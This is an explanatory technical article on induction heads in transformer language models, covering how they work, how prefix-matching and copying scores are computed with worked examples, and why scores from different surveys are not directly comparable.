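# Counting induction heads across language models: how many there are, which layers hold them, and how the count depends on model size and threshold

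## What induction heads are and what a survey of them measures

Induction heads are components of transformer language models that continue repeated patterns. When a word appears for the second time in a text, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to produce the word that came next there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described and named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied very small models. Other researchers have since looked for them in larger ones.

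A model's design doesn't show which heads will become induction heads. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained one 12-layer model three times from the same starting weights, changing only the token embeddings, the order of the data and the way the text was cut into pieces. Across the three runs, induction heads appeared at twelve of the model's 144 head positions, and no position recurred in all three. Researchers therefore have to score every head in a model to find its induction heads, which is what a survey does.

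### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. For each position in the text, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector begins as an embedding, a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds its result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one number, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that this token comes next.

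A standard layer consists of a set of parallel attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP works on each position separately, while the attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. At each position, a head divides a total weight of one among that position and the ones before it. A head "attends to" a token when it puts much of this weight on that token's position. The head then adds a transformed copy of what it read to the residual stream at the current position.

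Two separate pieces of machinery govern where a head reads and what it writes. With xᵢ for the vector at position i, and leaving out some scaling:

- attention from i to j: Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢᵀ · QK · xⱼ)
- output at i: the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ · OV · xⱼ

The QK (query-key) circuit determines where an attention head attends by comparing the current position's query with the key at every available position. A softmax turns the raw scores into weights that add up to one. The OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head writes after attending. Both circuits are matrices that training fixes. Elhage and colleagues show the separation with a thought experiment in which an attention-only model is run once to save every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The split matters when counting induction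 heads because a head can have the right QK circuit and the wrong OV circuit.

### How two heads continue a pattern

If each word is one token, a good guess at the next token in the text "Doctor Okafor rang and Doctor" is "Okafor". Two attention heads in different layers produce this guess.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Okafor" now holds two things: the token itself, and a mark meaning "preceded by Doctor". The vector at "rang" holds "preceded by Okafor", and so on along the text.
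2. In a later layer, the induction head builds its query at the second "Doctor" from the current token. It builds its keys from the "preceded by" marks. The query matches the key at "Okafor", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads the token at that position and raises the logit of "Okafor".

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the heads K-composition because the output of the earlier head enters the key of the later one. In its simplest form, the later head's attention score from position i to position j depends on the tokens at i and j − 1, and is high when they match. The token at j determines what the head writes but has almost no influence on where it attends. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

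The rule holds for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training. To test how far this account suffices, Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand in an otherwise random model of 127 million parameters. They used a few statistics measured on a trained "donor" model but none of its weights, then trained the result on 30 million words of English. It reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for a model that started from all the donor's layers and 88.4 for one that started from random weights. The donor's head start therefore required only the pattern-copying circuit, not knowledge of any language.

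The same experiments show that "two heads" is a simplification. The donor had two previous-token heads and four induction heads, so the heads do not come in fixed pairs. The heads also relied on the MLP in the first layer, which supplies a constant signal that a previous-token head uses to attend to the preceding position. Setting that MLP's output to zero reduced one previous-token head's attention to the preceding token from 0.99 to 0.03, and an induction head's attention to its target from 0.70 to 0.03. Replacing the zeros with the MLP's average output restored both.

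*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second mechanism for induction heads in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves that copy's position. The induction head shifts the position forward by one and attends there. The resulting attention pattern is the same as in the first mechanism, so a survey that measures only attention patterns will count heads of both types together.

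### Why one layer is not enough

A single head computes its attention score from the vector at the current position and the vector at the candidate position. In the first layer, those vectors hold only the tokens and perhaps their positions. The vector at "Okafor" doesn't record that "Doctor" came before it, so the query has nothing to match.

One-layer models copy more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that the heads in these models learn skip-trigrams, which are rules like "if token A appeared somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were mainly copying, meaning that they repeated earlier tokens where training statistics made them plausible. Skip-trigrams also cause characteristic errors. For example, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more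 likely.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) also prove this limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They define the task as returning, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Their proof uses a standard communication problem in which Alice holds k bits, Bob wants one of them, and only Alice may send a message. If she does not know which bit he wants, she has to send at least k bits. The problem can be written as a sequence that alternates Bob's markers with Alice's bits, with a question mark as the marker just before the bit Bob wants and another question mark at the end. A model that solves the induction task outputs the wanted bit at the last position. In a one-layer model, no token's contribution to that output depends on its neighbour, so Alice can add up the contributions of her own tokens without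 knowing where Bob's question mark is, and send him the totals. If the model is small enough, this message is shorter than k bits, which contradicts the minimum. The number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. A two-layer model needs only a constant number of heads, a constant dimension, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

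The theorem does not rule out a very large one-layer model that performs the task on short inputs, but training does not seem to find that solution. Olsson and colleagues saw no induction heads form in their one-layer models. They then changed the architecture so that each key was an adjustable blend of the current and previous tokens' keys, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. With that change, one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in using earlier text that otherwise only deeper models show. More recently, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reduced the task to a synthetic benchmark, and one-layer models failed it. In a two-layer model, the first layer's heads became previous-token heads and the second layer's became induction heads at the same point in training as the error dropped. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of transformers built by hand for particular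 tasks, also uses more than one layer for this task.

### Why the test text is random

In ordinary text, induction is hard to tell from memorization. After "Barack", a model will predict "Obama" whether or not the name appeared earlier, because training stored the pair in its weights. A skip-trigram head might also raise the probability of "Obama" by applying a general rule about names. A correct prediction, or even attention to the right place, would not distinguish these explanations.

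Researchers draw a block of tokens at random from the vocabulary and show it to the model two or more times. Memorised word pairs don't help the model because the pairs in the block occur by chance. The next token is unpredictable until the block repeats, when the earlier copy determines it completely. Elhage and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest test for an induction head, and the heads in their two-layer model passed it.

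Random tokens also give a clear baseline. The usual measure, the prefix-matching score, is a head's average attention during the repeat to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Fittschen and colleagues used blocks of 128 tokens, where evenly spread attention would score about 0.008. An untrained model scored about 0.006. They required an induction head to score at least 0.3, far above both values.

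The test shows what a head can do, but it is weaker evidence of what the head does on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that scored 0.85 on random repeats and also helped to translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that should be translated next. A head may also be idle most of the time. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes several heads in Google's Gemma 2 2B as "at rest on generic text", active only when something triggers them. One of these heads has the highest induction score in the model (0.94).

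### From two layers to whole families of models

Induction heads were discovered in two-layer models in 2021. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues looked for them in 34 Anthropic models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and scored heads repeatedly during training. Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum applied the same criterion to two public families, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. He found candidate heads mostly from the middle layers onward, including head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* uses heatmaps to show how every head in about 40 open models scores on the same test, which uses repeated random tokens.

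Surveys of induction heads try to establish how many a model has, which layers hold them, how both answers change with model size, and how far the results depend on the cut-off for counting a head. Olsson and colleagues noted that their measurements form a continuum, with a clear group of heads far above chance but no natural boundary around it, and researchers have chosen different cut-offs. Fittschen and colleagues count heads that score above 0.3. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take the top 2% of heads in each model regardless of score, which comes to about 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to exceed the 95th percentile on both attention and copying, and seven of the model's 1,024 heads do.

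A count of induction heads also needs to be compared with the model's total number of attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt list these totals for the models that surveys use most often: GPT-2, the Pythia family from the research group EleutherAI, and Meta's Llama 2. Dividing each total by the model's number of layers gives the heads per layer.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads |
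|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 36 | 20 | 720 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6B | 48 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Pythia 70M | 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Pythia 160M | 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia 410M | 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia 1B | 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
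| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |

A model's number of attention heads depends only loosely on its number of parameters. Pythia 1B has fewer heads than Pythia 160M, but each head is wider, with 256 dimensions instead of 64. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, while GPT-2 XL, with fewer parameters, has 1,200. Ten induction heads would be about 8% of the heads in Pythia 1B and 1% of those in Pythia 6.9B, so a survey that reports a rise or fall with model size has to state whether the change is in the number of induction heads or in their share of all heads.

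## How the prefix-matching score is computed

The prefix-matching score uses only a head's attention weights, not the model's predictions. Each run of the model produces a matrix of these weights for every head. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw N tokens at random and write the block out two or more times. Some researchers put a start token in front, which is a special marker that opens a text.
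2. Run the model on this sequence and save the attention weights of every head, as they stand after the softmax.
3. Arrange each head's weights in a matrix. Row i shows how the head divides its attention at position i, and column j shows how much attention position j receives. Every row adds up to one, and the cells to the right of the main diagonal are zero.
4. Average the cells where a token in the repeat meets the token that followed its earlier occurrence. The earlier occurrence is N positions back, so the token after it is N − 1 positions back, and these cells form a diagonal line in the matrix.

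For a block repeated once, with A(i, j) for the attention from position i to position j, the score of a head is:

- score = (1/N) · the sum, from i = N + 1 to 2N, of A(i, i − N + 1)

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) writes the score in this form. Researchers then average it over several random sequences. A head that puts all its attention on the target throughout the repeat scores 1.

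Other diagonals of the same matrix correspond to other kinds of head. Previous-token heads have their weight one cell to the left of the main diagonal. Heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current token have their weight N cells to the left. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) scores this last pattern separately as "anti-induction". That pattern's diagonal is one cell away from the induction diagonal, so an off-by-one indexing error would result in counting the wrong heads.

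### A worked example

In this example, the six-token block "lamp seven of river green tax" appears twice in a row with no start token. No token in the first copy (positions 1 to 6) has an earlier occurrence, so we assume that the head puts all its attention on position 1 throughout that copy. The table gives invented attention weights for the second copy (positions 7 to 12), with targets in bold and zeros left blank.

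| Current token | 1 lamp | 2 seven | 3 of | 4 river | 5 green | 6 tax | 7 lamp | 8 seven | 9 of | 10 river | 11 green | 12 tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 lamp | 0.20 | **0.80** | | | | | | | | | | |
| 8 seven | 0.20 | | **0.70** | | | | | 0.10 | | | | |
| 9 of | 0.10 | | | **0.90** | | | | | | | | |
| 10 river | 0.30 | | | | **0.60** | | | | 0.10 | | | |
| 11 green | 0.10 | | | | 0.10 | **0.80** | | | | | | |
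| 12 tax | 0.40 | | | | | | **0.40** | | | | | 0.20 |

The attention on the six targets adds up to 4.20, and dividing by six gives a prefix-matching score of 0.70. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score 0.11 on the same sequence.

The last row is a special case because "tax" ends the first copy, so the token that followed it is the "lamp" that opens the second copy. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) leaves this row out and divides by N − 1, which would raise the example's score to 3.80/5, or 0.76. That study uses blocks of 1,000 tokens, so omitting one row makes almost no difference.

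### A correction to the definition

Olsson and colleagues changed their wording of "prefix matching" in September 2022, six months after publication. They had written that the head attends to tokens "that were preceded by the current token". They described this as incorrect in their change log and replaced it with tokens that "were followed by" the current token.

Taken literally, the new wording introduces an error. In the pattern [A][B] … [A], the head should attend to B, which was preceded by A. The token that was followed by A is the one before the first A. The next sentence of the definition clarifies that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next. But anyone who programs the test from the corrected phrase alone will read a diagonal N + 1 positions back instead of N − 1. The head in the example would then score 0.04, averaged over the five rows that have such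 a cell, and would appear not to respond to repetition.

### Adding up several earlier copies

Olsson and colleagues repeat a block of 25 random tokens four times after a start token and average the score over ten such sequences. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, also repeat each block four times, but use blocks of 50 tokens and five sequences.

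With four copies, a token in the last one has three earlier occurrences and therefore three targets. Both papers describe the score as an average of the attention on these targets, but don't specify whether each row's targets are added up first. Each token of the block has one target in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth, so six targets share three rows of attention. A perfect head would therefore score only 0.5 under a plain average of all target cells. But Olsson and colleagues report a head at 0.85, and Crosbie and Shutova report scores of up to 0.98 in Llama 3 8B, so they must have either added up the targets in each row or counted only one earlier copy.

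*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) follows Crosbie and Shutova's procedure and gives the calculation explicitly. It sums each token's attention to its targets across the second, third and fourth copies, then divides by the 150 tokens in those copies. It excludes the first copy because tokens there have no earlier copy to match.

A score that counted only one earlier copy would underrate heads that spread their attention. Saanum (2025) tested this with sequences that contained the same tokens in several different orders, so each token had several possible successors. For the first three repetitions, one induction head divided its attention evenly among the successors from all the orders. After that, it attended mostly to those from the matching order. A score that summed attention over every successor would be high in both phases, whereas a score based on a single copy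 would change as the sequence went on.

### Dividing by all the attention

Yin and Steinhardt use a block of 50 tokens repeated once and average over 1,000 random sequences. They also normalise each score "by total attention mass". For the calculation they used TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining the inside of language models. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) contains the code of its head detector, which builds a second matrix D with a one in every target cell and a zero everywhere else. The default score is then:

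- score = the sum of A(i, j) · D(i, j) over all cells, divided by the sum of A(i, j) over all cells

The denominator sums the attention in every row, including the rows of the first copy. Each row adds up to one, so the denominator equals the number of rows, 2N. Only the N rows of the second copy have a target, so a perfect induction head scores N/2N, or 0.5. With a start token before a repeated 50-token block, the maximum is 50/101, just below 0.5. The head in the worked example scores 4.20/12, or 0.35.

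Neither TransformerLens nor Yin and Steinhardt mention this limit, and Yin and Steinhardt describe their scores as lying between 0 and 1. It is therefore an inference that the limit applies to their results, but the results fit it well. In most of their 12 models the top heads score about 0.40 to 0.45, and the scales on their plots do not run past 0.5. The models differ widely in size and come from three families, so it would be odd for their top scores to fall just below 0.5 by coincidence. If the inference is right, a head that scores 0.45 puts about 90% of its attention on the target during the repeat, and most of the apparent gap between these heads and Crosbie and Shutova's disappears.

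Papers that cite the same library can use different scales. Aoyama and colleagues also take their block length of 50 from TransformerLens, but they average over the second copy only, so a perfect head scores 1. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) divides by the attention in the whole sequence, as the TransformerLens default does. That formula also works on ordinary text, where the maximum is roughly the share of positions whose token has occurred before, so the same head would score higher on a text with more repetition.

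TransformerLens also offers a second measure. It adds up the absolute differences between the attention matrix and the target matrix, divides by the number of rows and subtracts the result from one. In principle, the score runs from −1 to 1, but an induction head can't reach 1 because the target matrix's rows for the first copy are all zeros, while each row of the head's attention sums to 1. A perfect head scores 0.5 on this measure as well, and the head in the example scores 0.20.

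### One pair in filler, and selectivity

Some researchers test a single repeated token. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, builds 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with one pair [A][B] in the filler and a second [A] later. Xu measures the attention from the second [A] to [B], so each sequence gives one measurement, whereas a repeated block of 50 tokens gives 50.

Xu's sequences are a harder test for some heads because they offer only one-token matches, whereas in a repeated block the match grows by one token at each step. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of match length in Mistral 7B, using 100 windows of 2,048 tokens. Positions that followed a two-token match drew more than twice the attention of those that followed a one-token match, and three-token matches drew still more. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found a smaller effect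 in two-layer models, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced an induction head's attention with a rule that matched one token, and recovered about 65% of the increase in prediction loss caused by removing the head. Adding two-token matches to the rule recovered another 10%. A head that responds mainly to longer matches can therefore score high on repeated blocks and low on Xu's sequences.

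Xu does not report raw attention but selectivity, which compares it with what evenly spread attention would give. With T tokens in the context and k target positions, the formula is:

- selectivity = attention on the target positions ÷ (1/(T − k))

For one target among 256 tokens, the even share is 1/255, so a head that puts 0.70 of its attention on the target has a selectivity of about 179. In the 12-token example above, the same 0.70 would give 7.7. Dividing by the even share shows how far a head is above chance, but it also makes selectivity grow with sequence length.

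Attention cannot exceed 1, so under Xu's published formula no selectivity in a 256-token sequence should exceed 255. But Xu reports values between one million and ten million for some previous-token heads. The code probably divides by the head's measured attention to other positions, which can be close to zero. Xu's remark that baseline attention can become too small for 16-bit arithmetic also suggests this. The two formulas give similar results for weaker heads but very different ones for very focused heads. A selectivity of 50, the level Xu requires of an induction head, corresponds to about 0.20 of a head's attention under the published formula and about 0.16 under the probable one.

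Xu also measures each head's selectivity for a randomly chosen target position, with 500 draws per model. This gives each model its own noise floor, which is useful because uniform attention is only a theoretical baseline. Real heads often attend more to nearby tokens or the start of the text, whatever those positions contain.

### The start token and attention sinks

When there is nothing to match, many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the sequence, called an attention sink. In Pythia 410M and three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu found that at least 70% of heads attended most strongly to the first token.

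If a sequence has no start token, an ordinary random token takes the first position. Olsson and colleagues warn that some heads that match prefixes on real text then get "anomalously low scores" on random sequences. They therefore included a start token in their prefix-matching test, although they left it out of their copying test by mistake. A likely explanation is that the training text usually began with a start token, and that heads that rely on it as an attention sink behave abnormally without it. The effect could vary between model families, depending on how each was trained.

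Attention that goes to the sink during the repeat lowers the score. In the worked example, position 1 takes 1.30 of the six units of attention in the second copy, far more than all the other wrong positions together. The TransformerLens detector has an option that sets the first column of the matrix to zero before the division. This removes all the attention in the first copy and the 1.30 in the second, leaving 4.70, of which 4.20 is on the targets. The head's score rises from the default 0.35 to 0.89.

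This option can also give an almost idle head a perfect score. Suppose a head puts 98% of its attention on the start token during the repeat and 2% on the induction target. Its ordinary score is 0.02. With the first column removed, its score is 1, provided that the head attended only to the start token in the first copy. The head prefers the induction target to every position except the start token, but it reads very little from it. A survey of the heads that move the most information should therefore keep the start token in the calculation, though removing it can help in a search for any trace of the pattern.

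### Block length and vocabulary

A head can score higher by chance when the block is shorter. Evenly spread attention gives a score of about 0.014 with a 50-token block repeated once, and about 0.0007 with a 1,000-token block. Aoyama and colleagues trained some models with context windows too short to fit a 50-token block twice, so for those models they shortened the block to half the window. Their smallest window is four tokens, which makes the block two tokens long. Evenly spread attention then scores 0.29, which would be a fairly high induction score in a test with a longer block.

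Long blocks have the opposite drawback. They place the target further away, with more competing tokens in between, and the head may seldom have attended over that distance in training. A low score on a 1,000-token block might therefore reflect a limited range rather than a failure to match tokens.

A fixed block length creates another problem, because the target is always the same distance back. A head that attended exactly 49 positions back, without comparing any tokens, would get a perfect score with 50-token blocks. Researchers can rule this out by testing several lengths. This was a real risk for some of the models in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, which had trained on copied spans of exactly 20 tokens. The paper tested its models on 500-token spans instead, with a separator between the two copies.

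Papers also differ in which tokens they allow. Olsson and colleagues leave out the most common and the least common tokens, and Crosbie and Shutova leave out 4% at each end. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* uses only common tokens, while Yin and Steinhardt sample uniformly. Very rare tokens may have appeared too few times in training for a model to represent them well. Very common ones, such as commas, may attract attention for reasons unrelated to the repeat.

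Vocabulary size also matters, because a token can appear twice in one block by chance. The head then has two reasonable targets and may split its attention between them. Such a repeat occurs in about one in 40 blocks of 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, but a block of 1,000 tokens drawn with replacement from a pool of 10,000 would contain about 50 accidental pairs. The type of input matters too. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* reports that prefix-matching heads had a similar distribution across three types of input, but their scores varied in strength.

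### Comparing scores between papers

The table shows how much the scales differ. Its last column gives the score of a hypothetical head that puts 0.70 of its attention on the targets wherever a target exists.

| Study | Test input | Sequences | Perfect head | Head at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 tokens, four copies, start token | 10 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 tokens, four copies | 5 | 1 | 0.70 |
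| Aoyama and colleagues | up to 50 tokens, two copies | not compared here | 1 | 0.70 |
| Fittschen and colleagues | 128 tokens, two copies | 16 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 tokens, two copies | 1,000 | about 0.5 (inferred) | about 0.35 |
| Xu | one pair in 256 tokens | 2,000 | 255 (published formula) | about 179 |

The number of sequences matters much less than the scale. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) averages over four random seeds with a 50-token block, which gives about 200 rows with a target. Crosbie and Shutova's five sequences give 750 rows, and Olsson and colleagues' ten give the same number. If the rows were independent, the random error in an average of 750 would be at most about 0.02. Sampling error can't explain why one paper's best heads score 0.45 and another's score 0.98.

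Dividing by the total attention divides every head's score by the same number, so the heads within a model keep the same order, and a survey that takes a fixed share of the highest-scoring heads will choose the same ones. Removing the sink can change the order, because each head loses a different amount of attention. Both changes alter what a fixed cut-off means. On Yin and Steinhardt's scale, a score of 0.3 would mean that a head puts about 60% of its attention on the target during the repeat, twice as much as the same score means in Crosbie and Shutova's survey.

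## How the copying score is computed and why many surveys omit it

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Copying depends on the OV circuit, so attention weights alone aren't enough to measure it.

Their copying test uses ten sequences of 25 random tokens. Unlike the sequences in the prefix-matching test, these don't repeat. For a head that attends to one token, the calculation has five steps.

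1. Take the vector that the head adds to the residual stream and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which converts vectors to logits. The result is the head's direct contribution to each logit. It leaves out anything that later layers do with the head's output.
2. Subtract the mean contribution, because adding the same amount to every logit would not change the model's predictions.
3. Set negative values to zero, so that only the logits the head raises count.
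4. Divide the value for the attended token by the total for all tokens in the sequence.
5. Rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

With lⱼ for the head's contribution to the logit of token j, and a for the attended token:

- rⱼ = max(0, lⱼ − the mean of l)
- share = rₐ / the sum of rⱼ over all tokens in the sequence
- copying score = 2 · share − 1

### A worked example

Suppose "lamp seven of river green tax" appears once, and at "tax" a head puts all its attention on "river". The contributions in the table are invented, and the mean is over the six tokens.

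| | lamp | seven | of | river | green | tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| After subtracting the mean (0.5) | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Positive part | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

"River" receives 2.0 of the total increase of 2.5, a share of 0.80, so the copying score is 0.60.

A score of zero is well above chance on this scale. A head that raised tokens at random would give "river" a sixth of the increase on average and score −0.67, or −0.92 with 25 tokens. A head that reversed every change in the table, lowering "river" by 2.5 for example, would score −1. The score therefore hardly distinguishes heads that suppress the attended token from heads that write something unrelated.

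The score also doesn't measure the size of the head's contribution. If every number in the first row were a thousand times smaller, the head would still score 0.60, but it would have almost no effect on the prediction.

Olsson and colleagues give the range before rescaling as 0 to 0.5, although a share can reach 1. This may be a misprint, or their code may have counted the attended token twice in the total. If it did, a perfect copier would reach 0.5 before rescaling, and the head in the example would score 0.78 instead of 0.60 after rescaling.

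Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues adapted the test for a larger model in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), using 100 sequences of 100 to 892 tokens. When a head attends to several tokens, they use the one that receives the most attention. They also apply a softmax before subtracting the mean, which exaggerates the largest contribution, and they omit the final rescaling. Their formula would give the head in the example a score of 1.0, so a cut-off from one paper can't be applied to the other.

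Both versions have a weakness in that an induction head has nothing to match in a sequence without repeats, so its copying score will largely reflect what it writes after reading the first token. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, instead measured copying on blocks of 100 random tokens shown twice. It took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of the correct next token, which keeps both the sign and the size of the head's contribution.

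### How often the two properties occur together

Olsson and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other for heads in their small and full-size models. In both groups, heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and the link was stronger among the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. The distribution was sharper in the small models. (Average attention can't be negative, so a "positive" prefix-matching score presumably means one noticeably above zero.)

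They reported no correlation coefficient. For models with more than 100 heads, they plotted only a subset, chosen to favour heads with high prefix-matching scores. The plots therefore support the claim that heads that match prefixes usually also copy, but not any estimate of what fraction of all copying heads match prefixes. In small attention-only models, the copying score also agreed with a check on the eigenvalues of the OV matrix.

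The study of sycophantic agreement allows a rough check in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where seven heads passed the cut-offs for both attention and copying. If each cut-off was the 95th percentile of all the model's heads, about 51 heads passed each test, and two or three would have passed both by chance. Seven is more than chance would predict, yet most of the heads that passed on attention failed on copying. The copying cut-off was strict, however, so a head just below it may still copy.

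### Why many surveys measure only attention

Crosbie and Shutova argue that prefix-matching scores are enough to identify induction heads, because less relevant heads also tend to copy. They base this on Bansal and colleagues' survey of OPT-66B, in which many more heads scored high on copying than on prefix matching, and even heads that mattered little for the model's tasks could copy.

The copying score alone is not enough to identify induction heads. A head that passes most of its input through unchanged will raise the logit of whatever it attends to, and because the score ignores the size of that increase, a weak head can score as high as a strong one. But the score could still be useful as a second test, since some heads that match prefixes may fail to copy. A survey could first select heads by prefix matching and then discard those that fail to copy. The many other copying heads would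 not affect the count because the first step would exclude them.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training examples that help induction heads form, using Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters. They estimated how giving an example more weight in training would change a measure of the head, which they call a probe. Their usual probe is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the token that should be copied. For comparison, they replaced it with the prefix-matching score, which uses only the QK side.

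They then trained models with extra copies of the examples each probe had ranked highest. The examples chosen with the attention-only probe did less to promote the induction head. This is because a head's attention weights don't depend on its own value and output matrices, so the attention-only probe can't pick out examples that train those matrices. Chen and colleagues conclude that matching the right prefix is only part of an induction head's behaviour.

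However, this experiment compared two ways of finding influential training data, not heads. Chen and colleagues had already used prefix-matching scores to choose the heads they studied. A measure can identify heads well even if it misses half of what they have to learn during training.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports Crosbie and Shutova's shortcut more directly. They gave the 14-million-parameter model a random pattern A B C, then a gap, then A B again, and measured how far the logit of C fell when they set the output of head 3 in layer 3 to zero. During training, this drop grew as the head's prefix-matching score rose. The two measures also gave the same ranking of model versions trained with more or fewer of the influential examples. The prefix-matching score was therefore a good proxy for copying in this head. But Chen and colleagues had chosen it as the strongest induction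 head in a very small model, so the result is weak evidence about the borderline heads that researchers have to classify when they survey a large model.

### GPT-2 heads that have one property without the other

*Interpretability in the Wild* studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should predict "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero. The table compares what some heads do in this sentence with what they do on repeated random tokens.

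| Heads | On repeated random tokens | In the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 and 6.9 (induction heads) | Attend to the token that followed the earlier copy and raise its logit | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and pass on where the first "John" was |
| 9.6 and 9.9 (name movers) | Score in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
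| 10.7 and 11.10 (negative name movers) | Lower the logit of the correct next token | Attend to names and lower their logits |

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are the best candidates for matching without copying. They lower the logit of the correct next token in a repeated random sequence, which almost certainly requires them to read that token from the earlier copy and so put some attention on the induction target. A survey based on attention alone could therefore count them as induction heads, even though they work against repeating the sequence. Head 10.7 has since become known as a copy-suppression head, a label that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes from work by McDougall and colleagues.

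*Interpretability in the Wild* confirmed the suppression with a separate test of the OV circuits. The test takes the vector for a name after the first layer's MLP, passes it through a head's OV matrix, converts the result to logits and counts how often the name is among the five highest. For the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), this happened for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, it happened for 98% of names for the two negative name movers, compared with 12% for an average head.

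*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium similarly lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to in the same kind of sentence.

The name movers copy without matching, at least in ordinary text. The sentence about Mary and John ends with "to", which also appears earlier in "went to the store". An induction head would attend to "the" and predict it again. The name movers attend to "Mary" because other heads reduce their attention to the repeated name. On random tokens, however, two of the name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, look like induction heads.

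### Behaviour or mechanism

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, traces this problem to two different definitions. One is the two-head mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described. The other, from Olsson and colleagues, covers any head that shows induction behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head with the two-head mechanism meets both definitions, but a head that uses another mechanism, such as matching several preceding tokens, may meet only the second.

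GPT-2's name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are induction heads by the behavioural definition, as are heads 5.5 and 6.9. All four rank in the top 10% (about 14 heads) on each score. The post suggests that some heads use the structure of natural text in complicated ways, and default to induction when the tokens are random and there is no other structure to use.

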